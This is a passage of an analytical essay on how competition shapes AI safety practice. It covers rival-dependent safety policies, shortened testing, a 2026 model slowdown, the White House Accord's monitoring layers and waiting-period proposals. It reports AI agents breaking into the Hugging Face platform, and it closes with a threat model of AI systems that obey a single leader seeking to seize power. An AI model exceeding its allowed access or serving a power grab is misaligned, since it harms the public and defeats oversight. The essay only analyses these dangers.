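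Scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of the period studied. The archive calculates or checks several measures of each structure's quality, so authors can't inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures into a quality index, which reflects how well a team did the work regardless of how important the protein is.

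They then estimated each protein's potential, meaning the number of citations a scientist could have expected before starting, from facts such as the type of protein and how many papers others had already written about it. They theorized that promising proteins attract more teams, and that each team rushes because it fears losing the race. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

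| Outcome | High-potential structures compared with low-potential ones |
|---|---|
| Chance of being in a race with another team | 4 percentage points (60%) higher |
| Time to finish | More than two months shorter |
| Quality | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

If quality follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.7 standard deviations would take an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

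Hill and Stein's evidence suggests that quality doesn't fall with a protein's potential only because important proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for complexity made little difference. They also compared other scientists with structural genomics groups, whose government-funded scientists aim to cover a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of those groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Quality fell more steeply with potential among the scientists who were competing to publish, whereas it should have fallen equally steeply in both groups if difficulty were the whole explanation.

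An experiment in a survey of researchers from several fields randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed their project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This is good evidence that competition itself causes the haste, though a survey can't show exactly what people would do in their own laboratories.

If a rise of 4 percentage points is a 60% increase, only about one high-potential structure in ten had a rival identifiable in the data. Most of the haste must therefore come from fear of possible rivals, or from some cause that the checks missed. The first is plausible, because these scientists usually can't see how much progress others have made.

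Later teams eventually made up for most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a whole new experiment, which cost more than it would have for the first team to take more time. Hill and Stein estimate that, at about $120,000 per experiment, this extra work has cost $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971, enough to pay for 19,000 to 55,000 experiments.

Like the biologists, AI developers compete to be first and decide for themselves when a system is ready. But a poor protein structure mostly wastes money, and biologists can replace it. A developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model or undo an attack someone has already carried out with a model. The biologists' rush is therefore better evidence of how people behave under competition than of how much harm a similar rush would do in AI.

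### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies' safety rules address the possibility that rivals will be careless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes which abilities could make a model dangerous and what safeguards such a model needs. Its lower danger level, High, covers models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The higher level, Critical, covers models that create a new kind of threat.

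If another developer built or released a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower the safeguards it requires of its own models. It would first have to rigorously confirm what the rival had done. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI says the last condition is there "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

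Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause as soon as it appeared. A reasonable argument for it is that if attackers can already get everything they need from an unguarded model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent little harm but still block some honest users. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether lowering them increased harm, and would do so while losing customers to the rival.

If every developer adopted the clause, they could not keep undercutting one another, because two companies can't each be more protective than the other. But a single developer without such a rule could lead the rest to lower their protections to just above its own. With GPT-2, too, the least cautious group determined when the public got a full-size model.

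In May 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By August, according to Constantin, it was rewriting the framework, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and its Astra model had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. It was still using the framework on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first Critical model. The rewrite could keep, change or remove the clause about rivals.

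Anthropic changed its position more. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

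The policy's reasoning is close to that of the 2013 model. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

In version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, Anthropic's promises depend on what competitors do. The first two promises in the table apply to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, meaning those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or that have dramatically sped up AI progress.

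| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed the competitors' safety, with delays if necessary |
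| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic would use its lead to take more care, as the leading team does in the 2013 model. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case in that model. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it leaves that to its own judgement.

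The promises also require evidence that Anthropic may not be able to get. Competitors keep their best models internal, so it is hard to know whether one is about to catch up or how well it controls its models. This secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change besides competition: it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. One of those requirements was security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, which a RAND report had called "currently not possible".

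In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version and was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments, thinks specific promises were a mistake and that public goals work better.

The new policy dropped a promise about future models but kept the safeguards on existing ones. Anthropic says it will maintain or strengthen its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do, and its first safeguards at that level were affordable. The change is therefore clear evidence that competition led Anthropic to weaken its promises, but much weaker evidence that its models became less safe.

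### Shorter testing

The most direct evidence about testing comes from a Financial Times investigation of OpenAI in April 2025. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that eight people familiar with the work told the newspaper that testers had recently had only days to assess new models and that the tests had become less thorough. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 went through six months of testing, while testers had days for the newer o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

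This fits the 2013 model well, since OpenAI had no close rival when it tested GPT-4 and had several by the time it tested o3. It also fits what safety researchers said when they resigned from leading AI laboratories in 2024. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, several of them, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, were concerned that the laboratories were putting commercial schedules ahead of safety.

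But shorter tests aren't always worse. Four days after the investigation appeared, OpenAI wrote in its new framework that it could now improve and release models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. A release that changes little may need less checking than GPT-4 did. The testers' complaints about thoroughness and resources are therefore more worrying than the number of days. OpenAI also gave human testers weeks to attack GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch in July 2026.

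Anthropic faced a similar choice in February 2025, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek profile of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff worried that the model could help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. The testers offered to work through the night and finish testing in 72 hours. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and gave them more time.

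After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful". So a company under heavy competitive pressure can take care, at least if the delay is short. But Anthropic lost little of its position by waiting a week, and the tests came out well. The profile doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it needed six months and a rival had a model ready.

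### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can push developers to be less careful, but argues that it can also push them to be more careful, in what he calls a "race to the top". In such a race, one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then makes other companies copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) stresses that the term does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

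Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. When a recruit accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He sometimes sees something similar with customers and the media.

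The 2013 model can account for this with one change. Suppose skilled recruits and loyal customers restore half of the speed that a team loses by taking precautions. Its score is then *c* − *s*/2, so a lead of 0.2 protects it as well as a lead of 0.4 did before. With *e* = 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If they restored all of the lost speed, every team would choose as much safety as possible and there would be no race to the bottom.

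It is uncertain how much safety work benefits a developer. The evidence about recruits is Amodei's own account, and he doesn't say which practices spread this way. Bloomberg Businessweek partly supports his account, reporting that by 2025 Anthropic had hired at least half a dozen prominent researchers from OpenAI, some of whom had criticised their former employers over safety.

The evidence on customers is more ambiguous. The head of the insurer AIG told the magazine that he had picked Anthropic for its focus on trustworthiness and on citing specific data accurately. Customers have good reason to pay for a model that doesn't make mistakes in their own work, but much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, because most of the benefit of that refusal goes to other people. The race to the top should therefore work better for reliability than for preventing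 catastrophes.

The best evidence that companies copy one another's safety practices comes from their safety policies. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months of it, and some companies later built similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI agrees in a footnote to its own framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI also credits Meta's framework with influencing its criteria for which dangers to track. GovAI reports that frameworks like these became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

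However, competitors can easily copy both a framework and its exceptions. In 2023, it took the companies only months to adopt the idea of publishing such rules. By February 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had rules that depended partly on what their rivals did. The writer Matthew Yglesias, whom Amodei has consulted about his essays, told Bloomberg Businessweek that "if you're racing, it's hard to be safe", and that he believed in Anthropic's good faith but was not sure it changed the situation.

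Amodei admits that although a company has more influence over its rivals' safety when it is in the lead, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite mistakes, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he now also wants legislation, which suggests he doesn't expect the race to the top to be enough.

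When a leading company publishes a way to make models safer, other companies can take more care without losing as much time. But when it releases a more capable model, rivals learn from it and the company's lead shrinks. In the 2013 model of AI competition, a smaller lead forces the leader to take more risks. Whether a safety-minded company does more good by leading therefore depends on whether its rivals adopt its precautions as quickly as they match its models.

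## What could hold back a release that the market rewards?

A developer may keep a profitable model off the market by choice, because a government tells it to, or because its rivals agree to wait too. The competition argument assumes none of this will happen. In 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model, the US government delayed GPT-5.6, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House.

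### OpenAI slows its own model

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. Staff then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also halted some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for succeeding.

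OpenAI had another reason to be cautious with Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the higher danger level in its Preparedness Framework. It would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests this may be the first time a leading developer has publicly slowed a model because of its hacking skills.

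People spoke of "the pause", but OpenAI held back several things for different lengths of time.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks, after the July incident |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Astra work that did not yet meet the new security rules | A significant number of workloads were still stopped on 18 August |
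| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Astra's release | OpenAI announced the slowdown on 7 August and began the release on 3 September |

OpenAI began releasing Astra just under four weeks after it first announced the slowdown. It had set no launch date, so nobody outside the company can say how long the slowdown delayed the release.

Anthropic did not join OpenAI in slowing down. A few days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before the first customers got Astra. Meta had also just released its Muse Spark 1.3 model.

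### Did OpenAI lose ground?

Test scores don't clearly show whether the pause left OpenAI behind. At Astra's launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 61 on its index of general ability, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that this was five points below Fable 5.1 and also behind Muse Spark 1.3. Soon afterwards, Artificial Analysis upgraded one test in the index and added another. Astra and Fable 5.1 then shared first place with 53 points, six ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the five-point gap disappeared when the tests changed, it is weak evidence that the pause set OpenAI back.

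Sales figures are more useful. Ramp, which provides company credit cards and tracks spending, publishes the share of its American business customers that pay each developer. In late August, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that this data showed OpenAI recovering. The August figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* and the October figures from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The July and September figures are calculated from the monthly changes that both report.

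| 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Anthropic's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 3.1 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

OpenAI's share barely grew in August, while Astra was on hold. It rose by 0.8 points in September, when Astra went on sale, but did not rise again in October. This pattern would fit OpenAI having lost a few customers for a few weeks because of the delay, but changes this small could easily have other causes. A larger loss also might not show in the table. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses supply about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers, so a few big customers could move a lot of money without changing these percentages much.

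A likely reason for the small effect is that OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 throughout. It was competitive enough in July that Anthropic dropped a plan to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions, according to *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026). Many customers don't buy the strongest models anyway. By early autumn, frontier models processed less than half of the text that businesses in Ramp's data paid for, because some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff.

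The pause also benefited OpenAI. Several senior safety staff had recently left the company, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. The pause does not seem to have alarmed investors. At the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while postponing its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

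Some observers doubted that safety was the only motive. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists the cynical explanations: the leading developers might want to keep newcomers out, control their spending before going public, or cope with a shortage of computing power. In the last two cases, a developer would give up less by pausing than it appears to.

So a leading developer could delay its best model for about a month without obvious damage, but this does not show that it could wait for a year. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, told Axios that keeping humans in charge "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause". Freedman thought the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was for companies to check whether their models behaved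 as intended.

### The government's delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had less choice about GPT-5.6. In late June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the model would go first to a small group of partners at the federal government's request. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. Altman hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later. By mid-July it was competing with Fable 5 for ordinary subscribers, so the delay lasted two or three weeks.

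The request came while the government's order against Anthropic's models was still partly in force. It was formally only a request, but Altman told staff that cooperating was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products overnight, so refusing would have been risky.

Technology investors and executives objected strongly to the delay. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called it "hugely bearish", meaning investors would value AI companies less if the government could hold up their most valuable products. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that developers constantly leapfrogging each other had helped drive AI's rapid progress. Others mainly disliked the lack of published rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, supports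 clear regulation but said it was hard to build anything "when there's a moving target".

The objection most relevant to competition was that Chinese developers faced no such limit. David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead official on AI, warned that the United States would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Axios reported that businesses and programmers were already using more Chinese models, mostly to save money.

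This danger was limited in the short run. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that the growing use of Chinese models had not visibly reduced the share of businesses that paid OpenAI or Anthropic. By August, only about 4% of Ramp's customers used services that offer open-weight models, and some of them may have used those services only for closed models. A delay of a few weeks gives businesses little reason to switch, but delays before every release could give them more. Such delays would also give Chinese developers more time to catch up, and American firms would lose part of the short period when a new model is most profitable.

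By August the government had a voluntary process for reviewing new models but had not published the details. Such a process removes some of the uncertainty Pincus complained about, and it treats rival developers more equally than an order aimed at one of them, if they all take part.

### Delayed releases in Europe

Europe provides a longer record of rules that hold back releases. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It examines whether each model reached the European Union and Britain at the same time as the United States.

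The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain. Such cases became rarer over time, and none involved public releases in the first five months of 2026. In the most striking case, the website and app for Claude 3 Opus, the highest-ranked model at the time, reached the EU 71 days late, although programmers there could use the model through Anthropic's developer service from the start.

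The dataset contains 68 delayed or withheld releases. The study attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law and especially its rules on training models with personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but most of the period it covered came before the act's rules for general-purpose models applied, and regulators could not enforce those rules until August 2026.

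These attributions are tentative because they rely on public information, and a company whose product isn't ready may blame regulators. Still, the study is good evidence that a rule with penalties can make companies give up sales in a large market. Britain had similar data protection law but enforced it less aggressively and clarified it sooner, and it had fewer delays. This suggests that delays depend on enforcement and legal uncertainty as well as the text of the law.

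None of this slowed the technology much. A company that skipped Europe could still sell the model in America, earn money from it and learn from its users. Because the study uses American releases as its baseline, it can't detect a rule or worry that holds a model back everywhere. It does suggest that by 2026 American national security restrictions may have become a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

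### From an open letter to the White House Accord

By the summer, many people inside the industry wanted a slowdown that covered everyone. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not commit any company to slowing down immediately.

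Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed (Amodei, 2026). The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors and progress had become drastically faster. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, because he thought a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

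Amodei had seen little point in the pause that some people called for in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

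1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives outside experts the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

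On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- systems that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems
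- an internal team that checks whether those systems work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure staff fix any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", and Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

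None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop or release models. The outside auditors could still matter, because companies are more likely to hold back if they can confirm that their rivals are doing so too. But a company that ignored an auditor's warning would break only a promise. Legislators might eventually add penalties, since the Accord says it may make sense to turn its measures into law.

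### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". The difficulty is competition law, which treats many agreements between rivals as cartels. Members of a cartel limit what they sell to raise prices. If AI companies agreed to postpone better models, customers would have less choice and might keep paying high prices for old models.

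In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges in the clearest cases, such as price fixing, and customers who win a lawsuit can recover three times their losses. These penalties are a large risk for companies that earn tens of billions of dollars a year.

Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. An American society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. A court might treat a pact to slow AI differently, since it would not directly concern prices, but no company can be sure of that before it signs.

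Agreements about technology can also break the law. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, AI companies would be holding back one they considered dangerous. But they would still be rivals agreeing not to outdo one another.

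A company can still pause on its own, as OpenAI did, and rivals can jointly ask lawmakers for a rule. Rivals can usually write common safety standards too, as long as the standards aren't a pretext for limiting sales.

Amodei's answer is government support, which could take several forms:

- The Justice Department can examine a planned agreement and state whether it intends to challenge it, but this doesn't prevent private lawsuits.
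- Congress could exempt a specific kind of agreement from the law.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow them gain a legal defence against competition claims. The government used this power for medical supplies in 2020.
- A law could order every developer to slow down, so that they would not need an agreement.

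### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's November essay mostly takes the last route. He proposes a law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, let others test and audit them, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how far AI could speed up its own development, and slow the advance of the most capable models more generally. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Two members of Congress had proposed a pause in September, but Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described their bill as largely symbolic.

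The cost of the wait depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose the next model would take *T* months with the old model's help, and the new one makes research *k* times as fast. Without a wait, the work takes *T* ÷ *k* months. If the developer has to use the old model for the first *w* months, it takes

*w* + (*T* − *w*) ÷ *k*.

The difference is *w*(1 − 1/*k*), which is never more than the wait itself. With *T* = 6 months and a wait of three months, the results are:

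| The new model makes research | Time without the wait | Time with the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 4 months | 5 months |
| 3 times as fast | 2 months | 4 months |
| 10 times as fast | 18 days | 3.3 months |

The rule would therefore have little effect at present. Even if AI doubled the pace of research, which Anthropic said it had not yet done by August, a three-month wait would delay progress by only six weeks. The effect would be much larger if recursive self-improvement took off, which is when Amodei most wants more time.

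A waiting period could also encourage release. If a developer can't yet use a new model for research, it has less reason to save its chips for that and more reason to sell access, provided the model is safe enough to sell. Patel's proposed rule, that developers must release a model before using it to build the next, would have a similar effect. Both rules restrict the internal use of models, which competition otherwise rewards.

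### Objections to slowing down

Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own rules for its own benefit. A large company can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a start-up can, so strict rules might protect Anthropic from newcomers. Siegler compares pacing to the yellow flag in a motor race, which requires drivers to slow down and forbids overtaking. This makes everyone safer but also benefits whoever is in front.

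Parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as self-protection. He opposes using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, even if they followed every rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A rule can also be in the public interest even if it helps its supporters. The risk of regulatory capture is probably lower if the strictest duties apply only to companies training the most capable models, because a start-up selling small models would avoid most of the cost.

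China is harder to deal with. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have trailed the leading closed models by about four months. If a waiting period delayed each new generation of American models by almost three months and Chinese developers kept their pace, the American lead would disappear after two generations. American companies would then have slowed down without making the world's most capable AI any safer.

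Amodei wants to protect the American lead by continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips, while seeking cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which Amodei favours for restraining China. Chinese companies also learn from publicly released American models, so slower American releases might slow those companies too. But restricting chips conflicts with seeking cooperation, since a government that is short of chips because of American policy may be less willing to accept American limits.

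The US and China took a small step toward cooperation in September, when they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents during Xi Jinping's state visit. The hotline can help prevent an accident from turning into a conflict, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Within days of the visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

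Regulators would also need a way to check that developers obeyed any limit. To enforce a waiting period, an inspector would need to know that nobody was using a new model to write training code, generate data or choose experiments. A developer could split one large improvement into several small ones, none of which counted as "much stronger". The entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned in June that companies might game any benchmark that regulators relied on.

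Amodei's answer to this is embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators. Someone who can read internal messages and see which models are running is much more likely to notice a violation than someone who tests the finished product. But evaluators depend on the company's cooperation until the law guarantees their access, and it is hard to imagine China admitting American inspectors to its laboratories. Amodei accepts that verification is a serious problem for global agreements.

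### Promises and penalties

Whether these measures work depends partly on whether they change what a company gains by racing. Imagine two developers that can each wait or race ahead. The payoffs to one of them, in invented numbers, are:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 10 |
| Race | 80 | 30 |

Racing earns more whatever the rival does, so both developers race and get 30, although each would get 50 if both waited. A promise to wait does not change these payoffs, but a guaranteed fine of 40 for racing does. Racing would then earn 40 instead of 80 if the rival waited, and −10 instead of 30 if the rival raced, so waiting would be better in both cases.

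The fine has to be larger if the company might not get caught. Racing is worth up to 30 more than waiting, so the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 30. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed 60. If they catch a fifth, it must exceed 150. Better inspection therefore allows a smaller fine.

A promise to wait is sometimes enough. Suppose racing alone is worth 40 to a company instead of 80, because an accident might drive away its customers. The company would then prefer to wait as long as its rival did the same, and would mainly need evidence that the rival was waiting. The Accord's auditors and Amodei's evaluators could provide that evidence even without fines.

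| Measure | Does it change the payoff from racing? |
|---|---|
| A company's own pause | No, although keeping worried staff may repay some of the cost |
| Government approval of each customer | Yes, by blocking sales |
| European data protection law | Yes, but only in Europe |
| The *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No. It asks governments to act |
| The White House Accord | No, but its auditors could help companies trust one another |
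| Embedded evaluators | Only indirectly, by making violations easier to detect |
| A legal waiting period before research use | Yes, if breaking it carries a large enough penalty |
| Liability for harm | Yes, but mostly after the harm has happened |
| Chip export controls | Yes, for Chinese companies, by making it harder to catch up |

The strongest measures in force in 2026 restricted sales. The government's request over GPT-5.6 determined which customers could have the model, and European law affected where companies offered their products. A legal waiting period would also restrict what a developer does with a model it never sells, but it was still a proposal at the start of December.

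## Who controls progress if the best systems are not released?

A company that restricts sales of a model still has the model itself, and the abilities that make it too dangerous to sell also make it valuable to whoever still has it. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to the partners in Project Glasswing, it kept the model from attackers but also from every honest organisation it had not chosen.

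Releasing the model spreads its abilities more widely, including to criminals, while withholding it means trusting a few executives, their partners and the officials they consult. How much trust that requires depends on how far ahead of everyone else they can get and how long they can stay there.

### How a lead could last

No AI developer has yet turned a lead into lasting control, because rivals have caught up quickly. Recursive self-improvement could make even a short lead much more valuable. Suppose the leader's abilities double in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3 and so on, because each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose also that a rival follows the same path three months later.

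| Months since the start | Leader's ability | Rival's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 22½ | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 times |
| 23¼ | 32 | 6.7 | 4.8 times |

The rival is always three months behind, but that lag puts it at a growing disadvantage. Progress could not continue this way for long, because experiments take time and chips are scarce. The rival would also reach the leader's current level in three months unless the leader used its advantage to stop it, perhaps by outbidding it for chips, breaking into its computers or persuading a government to restrict it.

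Research inside Anthropic may already have sped up a lot. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic's test scores improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of this speed-up to AI's help with programming, though with substantial uncertainty. On that estimate, AI raised the pace by about 80%.

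Anthropic, which had commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR found most useful because it might help other companies develop similar techniques. That commercial reason is understandable, but outsiders now can't check the best evidence about how fast a leading developer is moving.

Ordinary market forces could also concentrate the industry. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described fierce competition among developers but warned that the market might tip towards a few of them. Training a model is very expensive, while serving one more customer is cheap, so large developers have lower average costs. If training costs $6 billion and each customer costs $50 a year to serve, a developer with 100 million customers has to charge $110 a year to break even, while one with 400 million only has to charge $65.

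Korinek and Vipra's argument assumes that training stays expensive and that rivals can't cheaply copy the result. So far, rivals have copied quickly. But copying is much harder if the leader never releases its best model, so widespread withholding would make these assumptions more realistic.

Korinek and Vipra were also concerned about vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of a business. A developer whose unreleased model was far better at designing drugs could sell access to every drug maker, give access to one partner, or make drugs itself. It could then do the same in other industries. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic has advertised a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly what the whole American economy produces in a year. A company can't take much of that market by selling only a chatbot, but it might if it used an unreleased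 model to do the work of other industries.

### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed help from soldiers, officials and others who might refuse. AI systems that could do the helpers' jobs would remove this obstacle, so a very small group or even one person might succeed, including in an established democracy. The study describes three ways this could happen.

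| Source of power | How it would work | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A head of state or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader | Rules that AI systems must not help anyone seize power, and limits on how governments use them |
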